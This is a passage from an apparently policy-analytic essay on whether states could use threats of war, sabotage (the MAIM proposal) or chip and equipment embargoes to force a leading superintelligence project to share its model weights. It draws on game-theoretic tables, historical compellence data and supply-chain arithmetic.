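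Later, the danger is easier to believe, but action is less useful. The leader's defences improve, so an attack is less likely to stop it (*q* falls) and would do it less harm (*C* falls). An embargo also hurts less once the leader has all the chips it needs.

The table uses invented numbers for a threat of war. The threatening state would lose 1,000 if domination were certain, so *L* is 1,000 times the probability its government assigns to domination. That state would lose 200 by acting, and the leader would lose 40 by sharing. The two sides' losses are on separate scales.

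| Stage | L | q | q × L | Would it act? | C | p needed for the leader to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | No | 100 | Above 0.4 |
| Middle | 500 | 0.6 | 300 | Yes | 80 | Above 0.5 |
| Late | 950 | 0.1 | 95 | No | 30 | No threat is enough |

The threat works only in the middle stage. Earlier, the other state could do serious harm but doesn't have enough reason to. By the late stage it has plenty of reason, but the leader would rather accept the harm than share.

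A threat would stay credible for longer if carrying it out did less harm to the state making it. If a state lost only 30 by imposing an embargo, with *L* and *q* unchanged, it would be willing to act at every stage. But an embargo would probably hurt the leader less than a war. If the leader lost 50 from an embargo in the middle stage, *p* would have to be above 0.8 for the threat to extract a concession.

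The period could also be shorter than the table suggests, or never arrive, because *D* is unlikely to stay at 40. A government that wants to dominate will value sole control more as domination gets closer. If it valued sole control at 90 in the middle stage, it would refuse to give up the weights even if refusing meant a certain loss of 80. A government with no wish to dominate would give up the weights more readily, but other states have less to fear from it. Threats are therefore least likely to work against the governments that most need to be checked.

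Threats might still be worth making against a leader with good intentions. Patell and Guest warn that intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes those who hold it. A moderate government that shared its weights early would make it harder for a more aggressive successor to dominate.

The leader can also exploit the limited period by negotiating slowly. If the middle stage lasts six months, the leader can ask for clarifications, dispute the wording and offer a smaller transfer until the threat is no longer effective, without refusing anything. A firm deadline would prevent this, but to set one, the other state would have to know how much time it had.

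A state considering a threat may have no way of knowing when it must act. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, discusses a similar timing difficulty in a different problem, how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He argues that people understand AI development so poorly that they may be unable to tell when they reach a point of no return, and he recommends acting early, by which he means taking fairly modest steps to preserve options. A state that followed the same advice with a threat of war would be risking a great deal when its evidence was weakest, perhaps to stop a project that would have failed anyway.

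Uncertainty might also make the race less intense. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) found, in a two-state model, that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes it rational to pause in a wider range of cases. So the doubt that keeps other states from making a credible threat early on could give the leader a reason to slow down even without a threat.

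### Assurance

The leader must believe that sharing the weights will spare it the punishment. Schelling says that "one more step and I shoot" works only because it implies that the speaker won't shoot if the other man stops. Assurance is easy to give in deterrence, since every day without an attack confirms it. It is harder in compellence, because a state that demands a mile of ground has no simple way to prove that it won't demand another.

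The model can include this. Let *r* be the chance that the leader suffers the same harm even after it shares. It should now concede only if

(p − r) × C > D

With *C* at 100, *D* at 40 and *r* at 0.2, *p* must be above 0.6 instead of 0.4. If the leader also sees a 50% chance of another demand, and expects to meet it and lose a further 40, its expected loss from concessions rises to 60 and *p* must be above 0.8. A threatening state that looked determined but greedy might do worse than one that looked less determined and easier to satisfy.

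Several states could make the same demand, and giving the weights to France would not stop China from asking for them. The leader could easily give both a copy, but each copy would reduce its lead. It would have more reason to concede if all the likely claimants agreed in advance on one demand and on what they would not ask for.

A state that wants new versions of the leader's AI as well as a single copy needs the leader to keep complying. Schelling says that when compliance takes a long time, the side making the threat needs a pledge, a hostage, or the ability to repeat the threat. But a state that can repeat its threat to enforce the agreement can also repeat it to demand more. The leader then has only that state's reputation for keeping to its terms as assurance that it won't.

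Trading in instalments would reduce this problem. If the leader delivered each new version as its suppliers delivered each new batch of chips, either side could stop as soon as the other cheated, and neither would have lost much. This works only while each side still needs what the other provides. A project that has enough chips for the final stage of development has little reason to send the next version.

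### How often threats have worked

Researchers have studied compellence much less than deterrence. In a search of security articles published between 1960 and 2006, Sechser found 152 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title but only four with "compellence" or "compellent". To help fill this gap, he assembled a dataset of 210 compellent threats made from 1918 to 2001.

The dataset includes a case if one state explicitly demands that another materially change the existing situation and threatens military force if it refuses. It leaves out threats made during a war, threats against rebels or other non-state groups, and demands to abandon a policy that the target has not yet carried out. A demand for the weights of a finished model, backed by a threat of force, would therefore count, but a demand not to build the model would not.

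Counting rules affect the total. The Soviet threat against Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 counts as two cases because it had two targets. A long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts as one because Japan made a single threat of force. Sechser also includes bluffs and threats that the challenger may have wanted rejected as a pretext for war, because the target can't always tell whether a threat is sincere. This makes sense for explaining how governments react, but it means that some of the failures were never serious attempts to win a concession.

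Nuclear threats have a poor record of extracting concessions. *Standoffs* examines more than 200 explicit compellent threats and concludes that states with nuclear weapons were no more successful than other states, even when they had more nuclear weapons than their opponents. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. They expect a large advantage in nuclear destructive power to help if the target hadn't already taken it into account when the crisis began.

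Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) updated the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*. The version that Morgan and Bapat describe on the project's website marks the cases in which a state threatened sanctions. Recording threats matters because a target that gives in to a threat never faces the sanctions themselves. A study of imposed sanctions alone would consist largely of targets that had already refused to give in.

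*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used this data to investigate why earlier studies disagreed about what makes sanctions work. It found that threats of severe costs were far more effective than threats of mild ones, according to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a later paper on foreign aid and sanctions. That favors a state that could stop the leader's chip production, but the finding covers sanctions of every kind, and few of them can have resembled a threat to the leader's whole AI industry.

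Records of threats can also miss the easiest successes, in which the target gives in before anyone makes an explicit threat. If targets gave in at a hint in 40 of 100 disputes, and yielded to explicit threats in 18 of the other 60, a dataset of explicit threats would show a success rate of 30%, although coercion had worked in 58 of the 100 disputes. Sechser deliberately excludes implicit demands, since a threat might fail only because the target misunderstood it, but a government deciding whether to share its weights might well respond to a hint.

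Even so, a rate of about 30% is low enough to matter. Suppose the leading government both believes a threat and gives in 30% of the time, and each of the other three steps has an 80% chance: rivals see the lead in time, they have a sufficiently harmful threat, and the weights restore the balance. The chance that all of this happens is about 15%, less than half of the one in three that came from giving every step an 80% chance.

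However, the rate comes from disputes with lower stakes. *Standoffs* explains the failure of nuclear coercion partly by noting that the threatening state's survival is rarely in danger, so nobody believes it would accept the damage of a nuclear war. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would have much more reason to act, which would make its threat easier to believe. But the leader would also have more reason to refuse, since it would be giving up sole control of what might be the most powerful technology ever built. We can't tell from the historical rates which effect would be stronger.

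## Threats of war and sabotage

A government that can't persuade the leading project to share might threaten to wreck it. The best-known plan of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

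### How MAIM would work

The argument has four steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the rest, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody.
2. Rival states will understand this and won't wait for it to happen.
3. They can disable an AI project, and its owner can't easily protect it.
4. Every state knows this, so none will risk an open bid for sole control.

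Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two degrees of domination. A state with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure might subdue others even while nuclear deterrence held. A state that could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down every missile, would have what they call a strategic monopoly, and its rivals would survive only if it let them.

They offer two precedents for the second step. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These are odd precedents, because neither attack took place. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, gives a better one, the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons,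 which Iran did not have.

The means of attack range from less to more severe, and a state would escalate only as far as it had to. The last column of the table covers a further question that matters to a state that wants a share of the project.

| Rung | What the state does | Does it get the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on the developer's staff and facilities | No |
| Covert sabotage | Steals weights or quietly spoils training runs | Yes, if the theft succeeds |
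| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts data centres or their power supply, or deletes code | No |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or power plants | No |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens things unrelated to AI | Only if the leader gives in |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leader would find it very hard to protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would be very hard to enlarge afterwards, and the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Long before the machines were running, rivals could sabotage the site's construction or threaten something else the leader valued.

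Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this standoff already exists, but that states have to maintain it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, to make clear what would provoke each step of escalation, and to allow inspections, so that nobody attacks one that only runs a consumer chatbot. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

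In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates probabilities for a version of the argument in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war also at 60%. Together these give a probability of about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's guesses, and they concern a leader that slows down or stops. The chance that the leader would share its weights would be lower, unless sharing is an easier concession.

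### Sharing a project instead of stopping it

Getting a leader to share its weights may well be easier than getting it to stop, because it would keep the weights it shared but get no return on its investment if it stopped.

MacAskill and Hadshar want other states to get access to the weights, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want other states to be able to prevent a bid for sole control. The difference matters most if the leader ignores the threat. A state that wanted the project stopped can then sabotage it, but for a state that wanted a share, destroying a data centre only leaves the leader with less and doesn't provide the weights.

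A government that demands a share of the project can use MAIM as its fallback. This could make the demand more believable, because sabotage would at least prevent what the government fears. The leader can safely refuse if its rivals can only ask, but it may do better to share if it thinks they will probably ruin the project otherwise.

Sabotage does the most harm before the leader has finished training its model, but at that point the leader has no finished weights to hand over and can only promise to share them later. Once training is finished, the leader will have backup copies of the weights, which an attack on one building won't destroy. An attacker could still destroy the chips that run the model, though it would probably have to hit many more sites. The best time to demand the weights may be while the leader is training its next model, because it then has a finished model to share and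 a training run it doesn't want to lose.

According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of attack under MAIM gives states leverage to insist on inspections. Inspections would not give anyone the model weights, but the leader would lose less by agreeing to them than by handing over the weights. The findings would help other governments judge whether they needed to ask for more.

Theft is the only rung of the ladder that directly provides what MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind, and it may also prevent something worse. Delaney points out that a state which can still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion may never fall far enough behind to need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. A leader that secures its weights against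 spies could therefore become more likely to face a military attack. Delaney's list of policies for people who favour MAIM includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. This is strange advice for a government that also worries about terrorists, because they would benefit from the same weaknesses.

### Can outsiders tell when to act?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that other governments will struggle to know how far a project has got. They can watch chips, compute and data centres, but progress may come from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a way of learning from less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors to build its R1 model. When it released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said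 the model had surprised them.

A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. In one scenario Arnold describes, American officials see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, but the chips are for a national cloud computing service. In another, they miss a new kind of model and find out only when China has superintelligence. He adds that progress could come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, that many laboratories at scattered sites are hard to watch, and that spying for reassurance looks the same as spying to steal secrets.

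Public products are also a poor guide to what an AI company can do. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they have released. A foreign government that judged the companies by what it could buy would have underestimated them. But Axios found out, and a competent intelligence service might have known sooner, though a secret government project would probably leak less.

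Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide this week whether a rival is six months or three years from superintelligence. They propose better verification, which could eventually include AI inspectors that report only whether a site is obeying the rules. Arnold worries that such tools won't exist until after the dangerous thresholds have passed.

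A false alarm would do less harm if the threatening state had asked for a share and the leader agreed, since at worst that state would receive a copy of a disappointing model. If the leader refused and the other state attacked, the mistake would be as bad as under MAIM.

### Red lines

Even with perfect information, governments would need to know what justified an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people, would justify one. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss a critique by David Abecassis, who objected that this process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections estimate months to years, and that states could agree to act at an earlier stage if the process turned out to be faster.

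Delaney also argues that the leader could add computing power and automate research a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a vague red line can still deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how bad it would have to be.

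Vagueness works there because an attack that takes down a power grid is obvious and everyone already regards it as hostile. Training a better model is not obvious, and there is no such agreement that it is hostile. In this respect, a demand for the weights is easier to enforce than a ban on autonomous research, because a government can set a deadline and see whether a file arrives, even if it couldn't be sure that the file contained the leader's best model.

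### How much time would sabotage buy?

An attacked project might continue. Delaney mentions hardened underground sites and training spread over many places, though he thinks compute is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to sabotage. He and Peter Wildeford had earlier questioned whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. If they were right about the gap, a short delay could matter a great deal. A rival four months behind would catch up if it delayed the leader by four months, as long as the leader didn't delay it too.

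Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still influence a leading state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less alarming methods.

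This objection is weaker against a demand for a share. If the leader complies, it keeps its programme and loses only its monopoly, so it would lose much less by complying than from sabotage.

### Keeping an attack limited

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, restates the RAND critique that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when the decisive moment had come. Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other almost to the point of paranoia.

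Hendrycks and Khoja argue, on the contrary, that AI development is easy to disrupt, because it depends on huge data centres that give off too much heat to be easily buried. The two sides seem to have different attacks in mind. Delaying the next training run might mean disabling a few very large sites, while crippling a country's AI industry could mean hitting hundreds of targets. The more widely a leader spreads its training, the more sites an attacker would have to hit to delay a run.

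Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM means acting before a rival finishes, but see this as self-defence against a bid for total domination. They think a clear escalation ladder would slow a crisis down, since a state would begin with minor sabotage and give its rival time to negotiate. But the rival could use that time to protect its data centres or finish its model.

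Much of the argument concerns attacks that nobody admits to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible, because expecting sabotage from somewhere may be enough to deter a leader. Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), writes that threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter attackers who expect to keep their attacks secret.

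Covert sabotage is also nearly useless for obtaining the leader's model weights. A leader whose training runs keep failing will not give its model to France unless it knows that France is responsible and will stop in return. A state that wants a concession therefore has to claim the attack, or at least hint at its role, and so loses the protection that secrecy gave it.

### When governments attack first

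Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when states would go to war to keep AGI for themselves or to deny it to a rival. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND version of the paper, which lists four variables:

- the change in the balance of power that a state expects
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
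- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including the prospect of "excessive coercive demands" once the rival is stronger

War is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. MacAskill and Hadshar fear that a leading project could become a world government in those same circumstances. Threats of war would be most credible then, but war without a prior threat would also be most plausible.

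Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This weakens the case for counterbalancing, which relies on weaker states threatening force. The leader might use force first, to stop a rival from catching up, and a government that openly threatened to attack unless it received the weights would give the leader another reason to do so.

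Rendall and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so many policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's best systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage.

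They also describe ways war could start without a deliberate decision to attack a project. A state that was falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, much as the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to automate retaliation. Secret cyberattacks might damage one side's forces without its knowledge, so that both sides entered a confrontation expecting to win. The confrontation could begin in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Covert sabotage would add to this danger because it changes the two sides' capabilities without both of them knowing.

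*The Manhattan Trap* argues, more pessimistically, that if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, the United States has a reason to race, but other states also have a reason to fight. A government that uses these assumptions to justify its own project can't consistently expect its rivals to ignore them.

Much depends on what leaders believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a fictional AGI crisis. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Clark sees an uncomfortable choice, because telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, but not telling them seems indefensible. Counterbalancing needs leaders who understand the danger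 well enough to make a threat and stay calm enough to prefer a deal.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect anyone?

Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let one country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has not been able to make it stop building nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country so much weaker than its rival would have needed a powerful ally.

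If Fearon is right, a leading project could make its country enormously rich and still be unable to conquer Russia or China. Conquest would require either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

Some arithmetic shows how hard a disarming strike would be. Suppose a state has 100 separate launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is

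1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Even if an attack has a 99.9% chance of disabling each launcher, the chance that at least one survives is still about 10%, and a single surviving launcher might destroy a city. This calculation assumes that launchers fail independently, but one flaw in a shared command system could disable many at once. Fearon therefore wants states to keep such systems thoroughly disconnected from outside networks.

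He doubts that AGI could make the attacker confident enough to attack. The attack would consist of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, and a simulation would be only as good as its assumptions. The defender could add decoys or move its forces by coin toss, which even a superintelligence couldn't predict. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems, and states would look for ways around it. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

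Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds. Rendall and colleagues think the whole exercise may be beyond us, and compare it to gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. Fearon would reply that we can't plan for anything if we assume a superintelligence could do anything. He does at least identify things that intelligence alone can't overcome, such as missing information and the laws of physics.

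A more practical worry is that many of Fearon's countermeasures would take years to build. If an intelligence explosion lasted months, each country would mostly have to rely on the forces it already had. That favours countries whose arsenals are already large and well hidden, and gives smaller nuclear powers a reason to start improving theirs now.

A nuclear-armed state may not need the weights to survive, but Fearon expects AGI to help with much else, including cyber operations and the capture of territory that neither side considers vital. The weaker state would also be poorer, and its rival could run better propaganda campaigns. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can win, but few governments would accept a very high risk of nuclear war for a stronger economy.

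### Which states could make the threat?

Nuclear weapons thus create a problem for the claim. A state with a secure arsenal can credibly threaten terrible harm, but it has less need of the weights because its arsenal protects it from conquest. States without such an arsenal have more to fear from the leader but can't make a comparable threat. The claim is strongest if Fearon is wrong and AGI could eventually disarm nuclear powers, because they would then have a strong reason to threaten war and, for a while, the weapons to make the threat credible.

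If the United States leads, China and Russia are the most obvious countries to make such threats. Mueller notes that very few countries could bomb American AI facilities, and none could do so anonymously. China could mount a serious cyber campaign, and Delaney thinks it would start with something like that and go further only if ignored. American officials might take the early steps seriously but still doubt that China would go to war, because it has issued many "final warnings" without doing much afterward.

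China may also prefer not to make threats. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it needed and try to put the technology to use faster than they do. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest and don't see a moment of defeat approaching. Russia has less chance of catching up by ordinary means, so its threat of war might be easier to believe. It might also be the state an American government would least want to give the weights to.

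France and Britain also have nuclear weapons, but they seem unlikely to threaten war on the United States. Doing so would risk an alliance that protects them today to prevent a domination that might never come, and they have less reason than China to expect the worst from an American government. Britain's submarines also carry American-made missiles, which would make a threat harder. Nuclear weapons still give both allies some protection if an American government turned hostile. If Fearon is right, that government could not safely invade France, even with AGI, so France could bargain patiently by other means.

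Allies without nuclear weapons, such as Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, can't credibly threaten a superpower with war, and most depend on it for protection. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would have good reason to worry if a friendly state started fully autonomous AI research, because they too would suffer if that state lost control of the AI. That might justify a protest, or perhaps quiet sabotage, but allies would do better to use their industries, since several make things the leading project needs.

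If one of these governments accepted Fearon's argument, it might also look to North Korea's example and decide that a small nuclear arsenal would protect it better than a copy of someone else's model. Unlike a hidden warhead, the weights go out of date within months and need a great many chips to run. Such a government might therefore build a bomb even if sharing the weights reassured it for a time.

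If China led instead, the United States would be the nuclear-armed rival. It would be in an unusually strong position to threaten war, and its allies could hope to benefit from a threat they could never make themselves.

### Making the leader harder to hurt

The leader can respond to these threats by reducing what an attack would achieve. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They want the country to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep its options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

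Mazarr proposes a related plan called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers complete domination. If he is right, a country would gain little from a preventive attack and have little reason to demand the weights under threat of war.

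These proposals conflict with MAIM. Mazarr would harden and disperse data centres, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have states agree to leave them exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's decision to harden its AI development, along with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation that it was hostile. A leader could have innocent reasons for wanting its data centres to survive a terrorist attack. But other governments would see only that their threats were weakening, and they might act before the hardening was finished.

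Which approach is safer depends largely on what the leader wants. If it doesn't want to dominate anyone, resilience prevents a pointless war. If it does, resilience removes one of the few things that could have stopped it. Other countries can't be sure which kind of leader they face, even if it gives them assurances.

Mueller describes a third approach, "reassure and reward", in which a leader makes restraint more attractive to its rivals by being open about its intentions, exchanging technology with them or even deliberately leaving its infrastructure vulnerable. He thinks this is more promising for US dealings with other countries than with China, at least in the near term. Technology exchange could include some access to the weights, so a leader worried about an attack might give other states that access even if nobody had threatened one.

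Other states could also borrow from the Rideout strategy. A middle-sized country can secure its power grid, disconnect its military command systems from outside networks and prepare to keep working through a cyberattack. These measures give it a better chance of refusing the leader's demands, though not a share in AGI. Unlike a threat of war, they don't depend on what the leader believes.

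## Threats to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment

Allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, which can't credibly threaten war, could still refuse to export products that American AI companies need. Withholding exports would be easier than attacking, but it might do too little harm, or do it too late. The effect depends largely on which product a government withholds.

### Who makes what

The best-known chokepoint is ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography machines. The company also has about 80% of the market for all lithography machines, according to *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race* (Schaefer, 2026). Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with it in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Those 48 EUV systems were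 the whole world's new supply for the year, so a chipmaker that lost its place in ASML's queue could not buy a new one from another manufacturer.

ASML in turn depends on other suppliers. Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin, which give off the light, and mirrors direct that light onto the wafer. Trumpf supplies the laser and Zeiss supplies the mirrors, and both are German companies. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) points out that the light source comes from San Diego, where ASML has a division that grew out of the American firm Cymer. Either Germany or the United States could therefore stop the production of new EUV machines without asking the Dutch.

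The table gives rough shares for the main steps.

| Step | Main suppliers | Who could withhold it | What the United States supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, all of them | Netherlands, Germany | The light source |
| Photoresist and the machines that coat wafers with it | Japanese firms, most of the photoresist; Tokyo Electron, about nine-tenths of the machines | Japan | Some photoresist and other chemicals |
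| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, about half | Japan | Very pure quartz for the crucibles in which silicon crystals grow |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, about four-fifths | South Korea | Most of the rest, from Micron |
| Leading-edge fabrication and packaging | TSMC, about nine-tenths of the most advanced processors | Taiwan | Chip designs, design software, machines and some factories |
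| Refined gallium | Chinese firms, nearly all | China | Almost none |

American firms are also strong in the machines that add and remove material between rounds of lithography. They lead in etching, according to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024), though the Dutch company ASM International can deposit layers one atom thick. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea need both American and Dutch machines to make advanced chips.

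High-bandwidth memory is less well known as a chokepoint than lithography, but cutting off the supply would have a faster effect. Nearly every leading AI chip needs these stacks of memory chips, which sit next to the processor and supply it with data quickly enough. South Korea could not cut the United States off completely, because Micron is American. Suppose Micron makes a fifth of the world's supply and American customers need 80% of that supply, roughly the American share of AI compute. If Micron sold only to them, it could meet a quarter of their needs.

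China controls the supply of gallium more tightly than any American ally controls the supply of memory, but its control may matter less. AI processors consist mainly of silicon, and gallium goes into the optical links and power equipment around them. The quantities needed are small enough for a government to stockpile. China could threaten to withhold gallium without help from American allies, and it would have more reason than they do to want an American project to slow down.

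The United States contributes something to every step in the table except gallium refining. An ally that withheld its product would have to expect Washington to withhold something in return.

### Taiwan in the middle

If the Dutch government refused to let ASML ship machines to the United States, Intel and TSMC's factories in Arizona would suffer. But most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which would carry on as before. To restrict that supply, the Dutch would have to withhold machines from Taiwan as well, or persuade Taiwan to stop selling to American customers.

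Taiwan could do far more harm than the Netherlands, and sooner, because it ships the processors themselves. But it is also the supplier least able to risk a dispute with the United States, since it buys most of its weapons from the Americans and hopes for their help if China attacks. It would be risking its survival to get a copy of an AI model. If the Dutch cut off chipmaking equipment to Taiwan without its consent, they would hurt a fellow democracy long before they hurt the leading project.

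South Korea and Japan are in a similar position, since both rely on American troops and nuclear weapons for protection. The Netherlands and Germany rely on American protection through NATO. These governments could still refuse to sell, but each would be weighing a possible future loss of independence to the United States against a more familiar danger from China, North Korea or Russia.

An embargo that covered only American territory would also leave a large gap. American cloud companies run data centres in many countries, so the leading project could remotely use chips sold to Norway or the Gulf. To close the gap, suppliers would have to bar sales to American-owned data centres everywhere and check who was using the others.

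### How soon a cut would hurt

An embargo on finished chips stops the leader's growth almost at once. A cut further up the supply chain takes longer to work, because factories can use up their stocks and finish the chips already in production.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute. It expects to receive another 100 over the coming year and 200 the year after, in each case at a steady rate, so it would have 200 units after one year and 400 after two. The delays below are round numbers chosen for illustration:

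- A chip takes four months to get from a blank wafer to a working server.
- Factories hold three months of photoresist and other consumables, and their machines run for about as long without servicing.
- A new lithography machine takes six months to install and adjust.

If suppliers stop selling finished chips, the leader stays at 100 units. If they instead stop providing consumables and servicing, the factories can start new wafers for three more months, and the last of those become working chips four months later. Deliveries therefore continue for seven months, and the leader ends up with 158 units.

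If suppliers withhold only new machines, existing factories keep making chips at the old rate. The last machines delivered before the cut-off start adding to the chip supply after about ten months, which I round up to a year for simplicity.

 The leader's first year is unaffected, and in the second it receives 100 units instead of 200.

| What stops | Compute after one year | Compute after two years | Delay at the one-year level | Delay at the two-year level |
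|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 400 | None | None |
| Finished chips | 100 | 100 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Consumables and servicing | 158 | 158 | About 3 months | About 11 months |
| New machines | 200 | 300 | None | 2 to 3 months |

The last two columns allow for better software. Installed chips keep working through an embargo, and researchers can keep finding ways to get more out of them. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as *Sovereign by necessity?* reports, then after *t* months a stock of *C* units can do the work of

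C × 2^(t/8)

of today's units. Losing one doubling of hardware therefore sets the leader back by the time software takes to make up one doubling, which is eight months.

The delay could be much longer or shorter. Researchers need compute for their experiments, so an embargo might slow software progress too. If each halving took twelve months after the cut, the leader would need 30 months to make the progress it would otherwise have made in 12, a delay of 18 months. In an intelligence explosion, the halvings might come every two months with or without new chips, and losing a doubling of hardware would delay the leader by only two months.

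A software explosion that lasted six months would end before a cut in consumables had any effect. Only an embargo on finished chips would matter in that time, and it would leave the leader with 100 units instead of 150. Governments that control machines or materials would have to act a year or more before the danger was obvious. Taiwan, which could withhold finished chips, could wait longer.

The leader could also stockpile chips if it expected an embargo, or outbid phone and computer makers for the output of existing factories. Washington could order American chip designers to serve the leading project first. These measures would help most against a cut in the supply of new chipmaking machines, because that threat would give the leader the longest warning.

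An eight-month delay could let a close rival overtake the leader, but that rival would probably be China. The allies would then have handed the lead to China, an outcome the United States would very much want to avoid.

### Chips for frontier access

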